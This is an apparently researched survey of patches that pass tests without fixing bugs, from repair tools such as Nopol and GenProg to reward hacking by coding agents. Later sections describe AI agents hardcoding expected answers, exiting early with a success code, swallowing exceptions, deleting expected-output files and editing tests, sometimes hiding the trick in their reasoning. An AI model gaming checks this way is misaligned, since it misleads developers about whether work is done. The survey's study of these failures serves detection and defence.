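*Nopol* (Xuan, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that repairs conditions in Java programs and can build a wider range of expressions. The tool runs the failing test with the whole condition forced to be true and then false, and keeps whichever value makes the test pass. It assumes that this value stays the same throughout the test, so a condition that runs t times has only two possible sequences of values to try instead of 2ᵗ. For passing tests, the new condition must produce the same values as the original.

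Each time the program reaches the condition, Nopol gets a row of data, made up of the variable values Cᵢ and the required truth value Oᵢ. It needs an expression e such that

e(Cᵢ) = Oᵢ for every row i.

Nopol uses an SMT solver to solve this problem. An SMT solver is a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical constraints. It builds the expression from variables, constants, comparisons, arithmetic and the logical operators "and", "or" and "not". It tries simple expressions first and allows more parts only if those fail.

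Both of the upload function's tests require the condition to be false, so any condition that is never true passes them. Suppose the developers notice this and add a third test, in which the function must reject a 500-megabyte file. The buggy function already passes that test, so there is still only one failing test. The deletion fails the new test, but many other conditions pass all three.

| Reject if | n = 5 (must be false) | n = 50 (must be false) | n = 500 (must be true) | Sizes it gets wrong |
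|---|---|---|---|---|
| `n > 10 and n != 50` | false | false | true | 11–49 and 51–100 |
| `n > 50` | false | false | true | 51–100 |
| `n == 500` | false | false | true | everything above 100 except 500 |
| `n > 100` | false | false | true | none |

No test covers the sizes between 50 and 500, so `n > k` passes for every whole number k from 50 to 499, and only one of those 450 limits is right. Trying simple expressions first does not help, because `n > 50` is as simple as `n > 100`. SPR's exception also passes the new test, because the placeholder now has to be true for 50 and false for 500, and `n == 50` meets both conditions.

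Additional failing tests rule out some candidate patches but may still leave more than one. SemFix, an earlier tool, derives the requirements for a patch by symbolic execution, which runs a program on formulas instead of particular values. Le Goues and colleagues work through what it would derive for the triangle function, where f(a, b, c) is the unknown condition under which the function returns "isosceles". Four tests, three of them failing, reach that condition. They require f to be true for (2, 2, 3), (2, 3, 2) and (3, 2, 2), and false for (2, 3, 4).

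If the solver may only compare the sides with one another, most methods will find the correct condition, `a == b || b == c || a == c`. If it may also add them, `c < a + a` satisfies all four requirements with a single comparison, but it would classify a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 as isosceles. This condition contains no number from the tests, so a reader looking for copied test data would not notice the error.

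Whether a tool produces such an exception therefore depends heavily on what its designers let it use in a patch. SPR takes the constants for its new conditions from the test runs, which makes literal exceptions easy to build. Nopol takes constants from the program itself and adds 0, 1 and −1, because those appear in many real fixes. It would have difficulty producing `n != 50` unless 50 already appeared in the program. Angelix, a later tool from the same line of work as SemFix, uses symbolic execution to find the values an expression should have, then builds an expression to match them. This lets it work on larger programs, but it still has to generalise from the values the tests supply.

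### Literal matches, coincidences and narrow rules

Wrong conditions differ in how they relate to the test data. A literal match, such as `n != 50`, contains the test's value. A coincidence relies on another property that happens to differ between the tests. For example, if the 50-megabyte file were also the only one with a long name, a condition on name length would pass. A narrow rule uses the right property but covers too few values, such as `n > 50`, which fixes sizes from 11 to 50 but leaves sizes from 51 to 100 broken.

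All three occur among Nopol's patches. Xuan and colleagues ran it on 22 real bugs from two widely used Java libraries, and it produced patches for 17. They compared the patches with the developers' fixes and judged 13 correct, though Nopol produced five of those only after they wrote extra tests. The other four passed the tests but were wrong.

One of the wrong patches is for a method that searches for two values of a mathematical function. The developers changed a condition on the product of the two values from "at least zero" to "greater than zero", whereas Nopol added the condition `-1 == b`. Xuan and colleagues explain that one of the test inputs always equalled −1 when the buggy code ran, and that the patch used this number to control the program.

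A second wrong patch concerns splines, which are curves made of pieces that meet at points called knots. The method did not evaluate the curve at its last knot. The developers fixed this by changing a comparison between the requested position and the position of that knot. Nopol added a condition that compares the requested position with −1, the number of knots and the index of the last knot. A position on a curve has no fixed relation to the number of knots, so this condition can only have worked for the particular curves in the tests. Six failing tests and two passing ones reached the patched statement, and the researchers had already added a test.

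The narrow rule comes from a method that extracts the package name from the name of a Java class. The original method returned early if the class name was missing, but it should also have done so if the name was empty. Nopol replaced the check for a missing name with a check for an empty one, so the method now crashes when the name is missing. Unlike the equality chain, this patch breaks something that worked. Apparently, none of the 36 previously passing tests that reached the condition covered a missing name. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018), a manual study of three repair tools, describes similar patches that might work only for 2 × 2 matrices because the failing test used one.

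Some strange-looking conditions are correct. In a stopwatch class, stopping a suspended timer overwrote the time when the user had suspended it. The developers added a check that the timer was running. Nopol instead compared the stop time with a constant that stands for the "running" state. The comparison makes no sense, but it works because the stop time is −1 while the timer runs and a large number when it is suspended. In another case, a method sometimes wrote an unwanted backslash. The developers made the backslash depend on a setting named `escapeForwardSlash`, while Nopol used a neighbouring setting, `escapeSingleQuote`. Xuan and colleagues count the patch as correct, but it stays correct only while every caller gives both settings the same value.

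Even experts can misjudge these expressions. Xuan and colleagues give `sorted.length <= intPos` as an incorrect patch that resulted from too few tests, and `length <= fpos` as the correct patch that Nopol found after they added some. The two conditions appear to be equivalent, because in the code they print, `sorted` is a copy of the array whose length is `length`, and `intPos` is `fpos` converted to an integer.

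The kind of error affects which further tests would expose it. Almost any other file between 11 and 100 megabytes would reveal the literal exception, but only a file between 51 and 100 megabytes would reveal `n > 50`. A condition that matches the failing input by coincidence is harder to anticipate, because the tester would have to guess which irrelevant property it uses. Checking that old behaviour survives is not enough either, since a pure exception changes none of it. Yu and colleagues found that automatically generated tests helped against regressions but had little effect on incomplete fixes.

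### Language models that write special cases

Coding agents can write the equality chain directly, because they can open the file with the expected answers and copy them. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) measures how often they do this on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Each agent works in a folder that holds the problem statement, a solution template, a file of test cases with their answers, and a script that runs the tests. It has ten minutes, and can read, change and run all of these. The agents write new programs rather than repair old ones, but they get the same kind of feedback as a repair tool.

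To detect special-casing, the researchers held back 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten, without telling the agents. They flagged any solution that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. They also checked for changes to the test files and gave other language models the problem and the finished code to judge. For the three commercial agents, a person then reviewed every solution flagged by any of these methods.

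A solution counted as hardcoded if it handled some or all test cases without solving the problem in general, by storing answers in the code or reading them from the test file. It counted as heuristic if it used a structured method that worked for many of the tests but not in general. One such program, written by Claude Code, searched exhaustively for small inputs and returned 0 for large ones. Gabor and colleagues treat hardcoding as clear reward hacking, their term for optimising a reward signal at the expense of what the designer wanted. They are less sure about heuristics, which might be an agent's best effort at a problem it cannot solve.

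| Agent and model | Hardcoded (145 clear problems) | Heuristic (145 clear problems) | Hardcoded (9 ambiguous problems) | Heuristic (9 ambiguous problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 20.7% | 33.3% | 22.2% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 22.2% | 0% |

Hardcoding was rare on the clear problems. The 2.1% for Claude Code amounts to three solutions, and at least two of them failed even the visible tests because they covered only a few of the cases. Its heuristics were far more common, at 20.7%, or 30 solutions, but 24 of those also failed the visible tests. Three others passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, and the remaining three passed everything because the hidden tests had the same gaps as the visible ones. The six heuristic solutions that passed the visible tests account for about 4% of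 the clear problems.

In the ambiguous problems, the tests reject some correct answers or require a wrong one. In one problem, the task is to find any pair of numbers with a certain property. For the input 1, every pair whose second number is 1 qualifies, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). No general method would lead to that pair, so an agent can hardly pass without hard-coding it. The high rates in the table therefore reflect the faulty tests as much as the agents' behavior. With only nine problems, each solution also changes the rate by 11 percentage points.

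Another problem required a different number of decimal places for each answer, with no rule to determine it. An agent computed the result properly, then compared it with eight known answers in a chain and printed each one with the number of decimal places the test required. This has the same form as the equality chain, but it checks the output instead of the input. Gabor and colleagues did not count it as reward hacking because the program had solved the problem and the chain affected only the formatting. GPT-5, one of their judges, had flagged it. On the clear problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no case that the researchers know of, though the whole set had only 12 true cases.

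The three agents ran models from 2025. The May 2026 version of the paper adds newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and runs all the models with the same simple set of tools. Hardcoding showed no significant overall trend with release date. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, later and more capable ones hardcoded less, but the benchmark stayed the same while the models improved. Gabor and colleagues caution that the models may now hardcode on harder problems instead.

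An agent's special case differs from a solver's mainly in the information available when it was written. Nopol's solver, like GenProg, never receives the intended limit of 100 megabytes, so it cannot have chosen to ignore that limit when it produces a wrong condition. The agents in EvilGenie received the general rule in words, and their code sometimes broke it. In one problem, the statement asked for positive whole numbers, but the tests wrongly expected an answer containing 0. GPT-5 added special logic to produce the wrong answers and passed. An agent can also chain any number of conditions, whereas SPR adds only one. The judges saw only the finished code, which is weaker evidence of an agent's reasons than of its actions.

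Later studies of coding agents distinguish more forms of this patch. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* notes that a branch can recognise an input by its length or by a hash, a short code computed from it, so the agent does not have to write the test value into its code. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) has a separate category for agents that hardcode a worked example from the problem statement, which they can do without opening the test file.

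Work on larger projects also treats narrow rules as a category of their own. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes how a small coding agent was trained, lists the "narrow special-case fix" as a reward hack. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes code that branches on sample inputs or expected text from code whose logic an agent has shaped around the visible tests. Its example of the second kind is a change to the date library Carbon that may not work outside the configuration used in those tests. *SpecBench* (2026) examines programs of 1,500 to 110,000 lines and attributes reward hacking in them to features built in isolation from one another.

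## Patches that empty or suppress the output

The deletion and the exception both make the upload function return "accept" for the two tested files, so they would pass even a careful comparison of outputs. Other wrong patches produce no output, even for the tested inputs, and pass when the condition the test checks also holds when there is no output.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Take a program that should sort a list of numbers but sometimes leaves them out of order. Writing out the sorted version of every test list is tedious, so the tester checks only that the numbers in the output never decrease. For an output y₁ to yₘ, the check is

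ordered(y): yᵢ ≤ yᵢ₊₁ for every i from 1 to m − 1.

An empty list has no neighbouring numbers to compare, so it cannot violate the condition. Logicians say the condition is vacuously true. A program that always returns an empty list passes this check on any input.

When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a buggy sorting program, it produced a patch that emptied the output. In lecture slides on program repair, GenProg's developers say the tests checked that the output was in sorted order, and they describe the patch as "always output the empty set". According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms, the original program failed only some of the time, and the patch bypassed it entirely. A single edit, such as deleting the statement that prints the sorted list, could be enough to do this.

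A full specification of sorting has two parts. For an input x and an output y, it requires

ordered(y), and count(v, y) = count(v, x) for every value v,

where count(v, x) is the number of times v occurs in x. The condition on counts means that the output is a rearrangement of the input, with nothing lost, added or changed. The tests for the sorting program left this condition out.

| Output for the input [3, 1, 2] | In order? | Rearrangement of the input? |
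|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] | yes | yes |
| [ ] | yes | no |
| [7] | yes | no |
| [1, 1, 1] | yes | no |
| [3, 1, 2] | no | yes |

A test that also checked the output's length would reject the empty list but not [1, 1, 1]. A test that checked only whether the output is a rearrangement of the input would pass a program that returns its input unchanged.

According to the slides, more tests led to a better repair. The additional tests must have checked something other than order, because an empty list passes the order check whatever the input. A single test that compared the output with [1, 2, 3] would have been enough to reject the patch.

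This is a different weakness from the one in the nullhttpd tests, where the suite needed a new kind of request. The sorting suite could have had any number of inputs and still passed the empty list, because the fault was in the comparator. The patch is accepted, but it is not plausible in the strict sense, since it gives the wrong output on the tests themselves. (The exception would be a suite whose only input was an empty list.)

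An empty output also passes any check that every item in the output is acceptable or that the output contains nothing forbidden. A check that the program does not crash has the same gap, because a program that stopped immediately would pass it. *Program Repair by Fuzzing over Patch and Input Space* (2023) describes a repair method that deliberately uses this kind of check. The method automatically generates many new inputs whose correct outputs are unknown, so it counts each new test as passed if the program does not crash. But it uses these tests only to discard candidates that have already passed the original suite, so a patch that empties the output can survive only if the original suite also accepts it.

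### Exit code 0 and the libtiff patches

A program normally ends with exit code 0 if it succeeds and another number if it fails. Checking the exit code is a quick way to notice a crash, but it doesn't show whether the program printed or saved the right output.

Suppose the upload function runs as a small program that prints its answer and ends with code 1 if it rejects the file. A patch inserts one line at the top:

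```
exit(0)
answer = "accept"
if n > 10:
    answer = "reject"
print(answer)
if answer == "reject":
    exit(1)
```

| Test input | Required output | Buggy program | After the early exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 5 | accept | prints "accept", code 0 | prints nothing, code 0 |
| n = 50 | accept | prints "reject", code 1 | prints nothing, code 0 |

A test script that checks only the exit code fails the buggy program on the 50-megabyte file and passes the patched one on both files, although both of the patched program's outputs are wrong. The patch broke the 5-megabyte case, which is in the test suite and worked before.

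An early exit also counts as a functionality deletion, so the two kinds of patch overlap, but they pass for different reasons. Deleting the limit gives the right answer on both tests and fails only on a file above 100 megabytes. The early exit leaves all the original code in the file but keeps its results from reaching the checker, and anyone who reads the output of either test can see that it fails.

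Qi and colleagues found that 73 of the 78 test scripts for libtiff, the image library whose overflow check GenProg and AE removed, check only that libtiff's tools return exit code 0. They compared the patched programs' outputs with the correct ones. Of the 155 libtiff patches in GenProg's published results, 137 gave a wrong output on at least one test in the suite that had accepted them. Most of the libtiff patches from the other two repair tools did too.

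| Tool | libtiff patches examined | Plausible | Wrong on the tests themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 155 | 18 | 137 |
| RSRepair | 75 | 5 | 70 |
| AE | 17 | 5 | 12 |

These are counts of patches, and one bug can have several patches. For instance, all five of RSRepair's plausible patches were for the same bug.

Qi and colleagues understood that libtiff's developers had written these scripts, so GenProg's developers had inherited the problem. Such a test may be enough for a maintainer of the library, who has no reason to make a tool stop early.

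Qi and colleagues changed the 73 scripts to compare the image, or the descriptive data stored with it, against the correct version. Comparing whole files would reject good patches, because parts of a libtiff image file can differ from run to run without being wrong.

GenProg's bugs became part of ManyBugs, a public collection for testing repair tools. When Qi and colleagues submitted their paper, ManyBugs' scripts for libtiff still checked only the exit code. On the collection's website, *ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*, the maintainers now warn that libtiff's test suite is "particularly weak" and credit Qi and colleagues with studying the problem and providing alternative scripts. The maintainers explain that they rely on the developers' own tests for each project because they don't know enough to capture perfectly what the developers intended.

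Weak proxies may also explain why GenProg's success rate differed between two published studies. GenProg reportedly repaired 55 of 105 bugs (52%) in its developers' own study, but only 16 of 119 (13%) in a study of PAR, a competing tool. Qi and colleagues suggest that the exit-code checks inflated the higher figure. The comparison is loose, though, because the second set of bugs came from Java programs and GenProg works on C.

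Weak output checks do not always lead to patches that produce wrong output. One test script for gmp, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, left part of the output unchecked, but both of GenProg's gmp patches were plausible, meaning that they produced correct output for every input in the test suite.

### Early exits in GenProg's first patches

Two of the GenProg patches from 2009 look alike but need different tests to catch them. One deletes the statement in `uniq`, a program that removes repeated lines from a file, that stores each character as it is read. The patched `uniq` therefore behaves as if every file were empty. The tests checked only the exit code, but comparing the output with the correct output would have exposed the patch.

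The other is for `look`, which searches a sorted file for lines that begin with a given string. The program repeatedly halves the part of the file it still has to search. GenProg's patch in effect replaces the line that calculates the midpoint with `exit(0)`, so `look` stops before it can print any match. These tests also checked only the exit code, but the patch would have passed a strict output comparison too, because the correct program prints nothing in any of the tests. The `look` patch is therefore plausible, unlike the one for `uniq`. Only a test with a matching line in the file would catch it.

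The failing test for `indent`, whose patched version often cut files short, also checked only the exit code.

Besides exit-code checks, GenProg's patches have passed a weak check for endless loops. A repair tool needs to stop candidates that run forever, and one way to detect an endless loop is to measure a program's processor time. GenProg's developers report in the same lecture slides that the tool created programs that "sleep forever". These programs would never have produced an answer, but the check missed them because a sleeping program uses almost no processor time.

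### Swallowed exceptions and missing error reports

In many languages, a program signals an error by raising an exception, which interrupts the normal sequence of steps until some part of the program handles it. A handler that catches the exception and does nothing is said to swallow it:

```
try:
    save(file)
except Exception:
    pass
```

The patched program still calls `save` every time, but it no longer reports when the call fails. After a failure, the program continues and can still finish with exit code 0. A test that only checks that there is no error message or crash will pass, but a test that opens the saved file will fail.

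*TestJack* (2026) describes a method for auditing coding benchmarks. Its list of things to look for includes exceptions swallowed at a level that turns failures into passes. It also includes a form that is harder to notice, in which the handler still reports an error but replaces every exception with the one a test expects. For example, if a test requires a decoder to raise a decoding error when its input is malformed, a program that turns every failure into a decoding error will pass, even if it never examines the input and the real cause was a missing file.

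A checker can also hide errors without anyone trying to pass a test. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an example from software that runs language-model agents. An audit was supposed to confirm that certain conditions always held, but its summary counted only results marked "fail", and checks that crashed were marked "error". The audit therefore reported that all the conditions held even when some checks had crashed.

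The fault in the later example lasted for months. The code for 67 checks was stored under a different field name from the one the audit read, so the audit ran an empty piece of code for each check instead. This always passed because empty code produces no failures, just as an empty list counts as in order. The fault came to light when a new check failed to detect sabotage meant to confirm that it worked.

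A repair tool can also remove an error report by deleting the code that produces it. In one lighttpd bug, an unknown configuration setting shut down the server. The developers extended the parser, which reads the configuration file, to handle the new settings. The patches from GenProg, AE and Kali instead deleted the parser's error-handling code.

Coding agents make similar changes. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a survey of failures by coding assistants, reports that one agent responded to a type-mismatch error by silently commenting out code. A type mismatch occurs when a program supplies one kind of value where it needs another, so the error message may be the only sign of a real mistake.

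Another language model reviewing the code may not notice suppressed failures. *AIRA* (2026), which proposes a way to inspect AI-generated code for such failures, compared a rule-based scanner with a language model on two files. The scanner flagged 15 issues, and the model passed the code on all of them. *AIRA* interprets this as a tendency of language models to suppress failures when reviewing code as well as when writing it. However, two files are a small sample, and a rule-based scanner can flag harmless code, so the disagreement does not prove that the model was wrong.

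Sometimes a correct patch should remove output. In three of the Wireshark bugs in GenProg's benchmark, a developer had left a debugging option on, so the program filled the screen and a log file with technical messages that the correct version does not print. Even for these bugs, the tools that found plausible patches did not find correct ones.

### Coding models that end the test run early

Developers train many coding models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The reward often comes from running tests on the finished code, so the training, much like GenProg's search, can favour code that passes the tests without doing the task. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists exiting early with a success status among the known ways to do this.

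*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces reasoning that OpenAI models wrote during training. In one passage, a model writes that the tests call a particular component with empty input and that it will return success immediately in that case. This combines special-casing with an early return. Unlike GenProg's edits, this one comes with a written explanation that describes it as a hack.

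In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute also built this weakness into training environments to study it. The environments treat a program as successful if it exits with code 0 before the tests have made their comparisons. The researchers left out problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in one try, partly to make training more efficient.

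Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed figures in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. At Meta, they trained four small open models on 1,461 difficult programming problems. The test program and the submitted code ran in the same process, so a submission that ended the process also ended the test run. If the process ended with a success code, the training system recorded a pass. The system had two other loopholes, one involving objects that count as equal to everything and the other involving the test program's configuration.

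Hu and colleagues used a stricter check for their own measurements. It runs the solution in a separate process, calls the required function and compares the returned value with the right answer. A program that stops early fails because it returns no value. The researchers counted a submission as a confirmed hack only if it passed the original tests, failed the stricter check and contained one of the three known tricks.

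In one version of the experiment, the models first learned about the test environment from synthetic documents, and their instructions during reinforcement learning did not mention reward hacking. All four models learned to cheat. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mainly exited early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B adopted the early exit later and less often. In confirmed hacks by Gemma and Llama, the written reasoning almost always omitted the trick or presented it as legitimate. In another version, the instructions described the tricks. Telling the models not to use them delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it.

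Hu and colleagues then showed code from the trained Gemma model to other models without this training. The table below gives the percentages of confirmed hacks when a model saw five examples.

| Model | First attempt | Revisions after a failure | Revisions after a failure, examples from a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.0 | 25.1 | 54.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.2 | 13.6 | 42.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.3 | 35.0 | 91.3 |
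| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 15.8 | 82.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3 | 32.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 25.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 16.6 |

The percentages for revisions include only cases in which the first attempt failed the tests, so they have a different base from the percentages for first attempts. The examples in the last column came from a Gemini 3.1 Pro agent at the sixth step of a chain in which each agent worked from the previous agent's code. Along the chain, the comments justifying the early exit became more frequent and more persuasive. GPT-5.5 almost never copied the early exit on its first attempt, but it did so in about a quarter of revisions when the examples came from the chain.

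These rates measure imitation, so they do not show how often the models would exit early without seeing examples. In a related experiment, which did not include GPT-5.5, a model with no training in the tricks wrote plans for the others to follow, and at most 1% of problems led to a confirmed hack. Hu and colleagues also found that the early exit spread less readily than changes to the test configuration. They suggest this is because a bare exit call looks unrelated to the problem, while a configuration file resembles something a programmer might reuse.

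EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a broader test with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploitable check. After training on examples of 13 kinds, GPT-OSS 20B exploited the other 13 in roughly 25% of cases overall, without any prompt to look for exploits. Under the same conditions, Qwen 3 32B's overall rate was under 5%. The Qwen 3 models learned very little cheating from reinforcement learning alone, and many of the apparent hacks in those runs were genuine attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that an incomplete test had missed. A submission that passes a weak check and fails a strong one may be a mistake, so Hu and colleagues also looked for the trick in the code.

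## Patches that alter the test harness or the expected-output files

A patch can pass by interfering with the test harness (the scripts and programs that run the tests and report the results), whereas deletions, special cases and early exits change only what the program does. The harness usually runs on the same machine as the program, so a patched program can often reach the files and processes that the result depends on.

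The earlier definition counted a patch as accepted if every comparator cᵢ passed the output f(xᵢ). That left out the machine. Let E stand for everything else the check uses, such as the stored right answer and the interpreter that runs the test script. The condition for acceptance is then

cᵢ(f(xᵢ), E) = pass for every i from 1 to k.

Running a patched program can change the test harness or the expected-output files before the test compares outputs. A program with the wrong output may then pass, because the test uses the changed files.

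| Shared with the program | How the program can affect the check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Delete or overwrite the stored right answers | The deleted expected-output file |
| Interpreter | Break the script that runs the tests | GenProg's PHP patches |
| Process | End the test run, or take over part of the comparison | Objects that count as equal to everything |
| Time and memory | Avoid a limit, or use up what the repair tool needs | Programs that sleep forever |

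Test results can depend on the machine in ways unrelated to the patch. In their lecture slides, Le Goues and colleagues mention tests from large open-source programs that passed only before December 31, 2012, and others that compared file modification times with fixed values.

### The deleted expected-output file

The best-known case comes from GenProg's experiments with repairing compiled programs. According to slides about the experiments, the tests compared `your-output.txt`, which held the patched program's output, with `trusted-output.txt`, the expected-output file. GenProg's patch deleted `trusted-output.txt` and printed nothing.

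The slides do not show the test code, and neither does *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which also tells the story. But a short script can reproduce the effect:

```
run the program and save what it prints in your-output.txt
differences = whatever "diff your-output.txt trusted-output.txt" prints
if differences is empty:
    pass
```

The Unix command `diff` lists the lines in which two files differ. If one of the files is missing, `diff` writes an error message to standard error and lists no differences, so the script finds nothing in `differences` and records a pass.

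A second possible script reads both files itself and treats a missing file as an empty one. It would pass a program that deleted the expected output and printed nothing, because both texts would be empty. The two scripts give different results for a program that still prints something. Suppose the upload function runs on the 50-megabyte file, for which the right answer is "accept".

| Expected-output file | Program prints | Script that looks for listed differences | Script that treats a missing file as empty |
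|---|---|---|---|
| present | "reject" | fail | fail |
| deleted | nothing | pass | pass |
| deleted | "reject" | pass | fail |

The slides describe a patch that both deletes the file and prints nothing, as the second script would require. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* adds that every other candidate in the population also received a perfect score, although the programs were clearly broken. That fits the first script better, since broken programs that still printed something would fail the second. The real test may have differed from both scripts.

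A script that required `diff` to exit with code 0 would have rejected the patch, because `diff` returns 0 if the files match, 1 if they differ and 2 if it cannot read one of them. Checking an exit code was, however, the weak point of the libtiff tests.

Random edits could produce a program that deletes files by rearranging instructions it already contains. In *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, Schulte, Forrest and Weimer (2010) describe a version of the method that works on assembly code, the low-level instructions into which a compiler translates a program. It copies, deletes and swaps whole instructions without changing the inside of any of them. They do not mention a deleted file, but they warn that the edits include no safety checks, so a variant can end up running arbitrary code. For example, a program that cleans up its own temporary files already contains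 an instruction that deletes a file, and swapping two nearby instructions might be enough to give it the wrong file name.

As a precaution, Schulte and colleagues ran the variants in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, and stopped any test that ran longer than eight seconds. They also left out two programs from the earlier GenProg experiments, `atris` and `flex`, because the test set-up did not isolate runaway variants well enough. A virtual machine protects its host computer but not an expected-output file stored inside it with the variants.

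### Why one deletion raised every score

A repair tool scores many candidate patches against the same tests. If the patches all share one copy of the expected-output file and nothing restores it, a patch that deletes the file affects every patch tested afterwards.

GenProg might test a population of 40 variants of the upload function one after another with the first script above. If the tenth variant deletes the stored answers to both tests, it passes both, and so do the 30 variants after it, whatever they print. Those 31 variants then have the full score of 11, while the first nine keep the scores they earned. The original buggy function would also score 11 if GenProg tested it again.

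*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes the same sudden change, with many perfect solutions appearing at once after several generations. The researchers found the cause only by inspecting the programs. GenProg's published algorithm stops at the first variant that passes every test, so this version presumably scored a whole generation before stopping, or tested several variants in parallel.

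Schulte and colleagues point out that each variant's fitness is evaluated independently, so the evaluations are easy to run in parallel. They are no longer independent if variants can delete a shared file. Variant 11's score then depends on what variant 10 did, even if the search has already discarded variant 10.

The deletion could also cause GenProg's clean-up step to report the original buggy program as the repair. With the expected output still missing and a script that passes everything, no edit changes the test results, so the clean-up would remove every edit, including the one that deleted the file. If the tool restored the file before each test, the clean-up would keep the deletion, and a person reading the patch could at least see it.

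### The PHP interpreter that ran its own tests

The deleted file is a single anecdote, but a fault of the same general kind accounts for much of GenProg's best-known result. Of the 55 bugs that GenProg reportedly repaired in 2012, 28 were in the PHP interpreter, the program that runs code written in PHP. Qi and colleagues found that only 29 of the patches for those 28 bugs were plausible, and that these covered just five bugs. The other 23 make up most of the 37 bugs that dropped out when they compared outputs properly. (Their paper gives the total number of PHP patches as both 196 and 167, so the number of implausible ones is uncertain, but it is well over 100 either way.)

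Two faults combined to produce this. The first was that PHP's developers had written their test script in PHP. GenProg's harness ran that script on the patched interpreter, using a command of this form:

```
patched-php  test-script  -p patched-php  test-file
```

The interpreter appears twice. The second copy is the one being tested and runs the test file, while the first runs the script that checks whether the second passed. A patch that damages the interpreter therefore also damages the script.

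The second fault was in how the harness read the result. When a program ends on a Unix system, its parent receives a status number that combines two pieces of information:

status = 256 × (exit code) + (signal number).

The signal number is 0 if the program ended by itself. If the operating system stopped it, the number identifies the reason. For example, signal 11 on Linux is a segmentation fault, which usually means the program tried to access memory it wasn't allowed to use. GenProg's harness dropped the lowest eight bits of the status, which include the signal number, and accepted the patch if the result was 0.

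| How the test script ended | Status | After dropping the lowest 8 bits | Recorded as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally, with exit code 0 | 0 | 0 | pass |
| Normally, with exit code 1 | 256 | 1 | fail |
| Crashed with a segmentation fault | 11 | 0 | pass |

Because the exit code was extracted by dropping eight bits, a crash looked the same as success. The slides describe the resulting patch as "always segfault" and attribute it to a mismatch in how PHP's own harness and GenProg's wrapper handled the bit shifting. Le Goues and colleagues also ask who would be responsible for such an error in a company. Extracting the exit code this way is ordinary, and so is testing PHP with PHP, but combining them with a tool that tries large numbers of damaged interpreters caused the problem.

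Qi and colleagues identify another way for a PHP patch to pass, this time without crashing: the patched interpreter can make the test script exit with code 0 even though a test has failed. Checking the full exit status would not catch this, because the status really is 0. Running the script on an undamaged copy of PHP would solve both problems, since the script could then keep running after a crash in the patched copy and report it as a failure.

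The ManyBugs maintainers therefore corrected the collection in two parts. By the time Qi and colleagues submitted their paper, the misread crash had been fixed, but the harness still used the patched interpreter to run the tests. Only 7 of the 22 PHP patches reported for AE, another repair tool, were plausible, which Qi and colleagues consider consistent with the same weaknesses in GenProg's testing infrastructure.

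### Time limits, memory and the parent shell

The GenProg variants that slept forever got past a limit on processor time. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them, but an eight-second deadline like the one Schulte and colleagues used will also stop some correct programs if the machine is slow.

Sleeping does not make a program pass a test that requires an answer. It only keeps the program from being thrown out, and meanwhile the test run waits. Other variants on the list in the slides interfered with the search without earning any score for it:

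- Some killed the parent shell, the program that had started the test and was waiting for its result.
- Some requested memory in an endless loop. When Linux runs out of memory, it picks a program and ends it, and in these cases it sometimes ended GenProg.
- Some sent so many emails to the developers that Amazon, whose computers they were renting, warned them that they looked like spammers.

Compilation caused a similar problem. Some programs, including language interpreters, run during their own build. Le Goues and colleagues had prepared for endless loops during the tests, but a damaged variant of such a program could also get stuck while compiling. Schulte and colleagues also had trouble at this stage because standard tools often stalled on mutated assembly code.

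A search that runs thousands of randomly altered programs will sometimes run one that does harm. Selection plays no part in failures such as killing a shell or filling up the memory, even though they can look like sabotage, because they do not raise a program's fitness. Selection does matter for the deleted file and the PHP crash, because those variants received full scores. In later work on distributing repairs across smartphones, Schulte, DiLorenzo and colleagues concluded that sandboxing, or confining a program so that it cannot affect anything outside, is crucial.

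### Breaking a check and rewriting a test

None of these GenProg variants changed what a test required. The variant that deleted a file came closest, but it only removed the correct expected output and did not replace it with incorrect output. Restoring the file, or correcting how the harness handles a crash, is enough for the original tests to reject the patch.

A patch can also change the answer a test requires. In the upload function's suite, it could change the required answer for the 50-megabyte file from "accept" to "reject". The buggy function then passes both tests with no change to its code. The harness still compares the outputs correctly, so repairing it won't reveal the problem. Only a comparison with the old test, or with a description of what the function is for, will show that the required answer is wrong.

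Editing a test can also be the right repair, as it was for some of the Java builds that jKali patched. An edited test is therefore a reason to look more closely, but does not by itself show that anyone evaded the task.

GenProg edits only the program, so it can affect a test result only through the program's behavior. A coding agent can usually also edit the test file and change the expected output. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites a developer's complaint that an assistant responded to failing tests by deleting the test file.

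### ImpossibleBench and its contradictory tests

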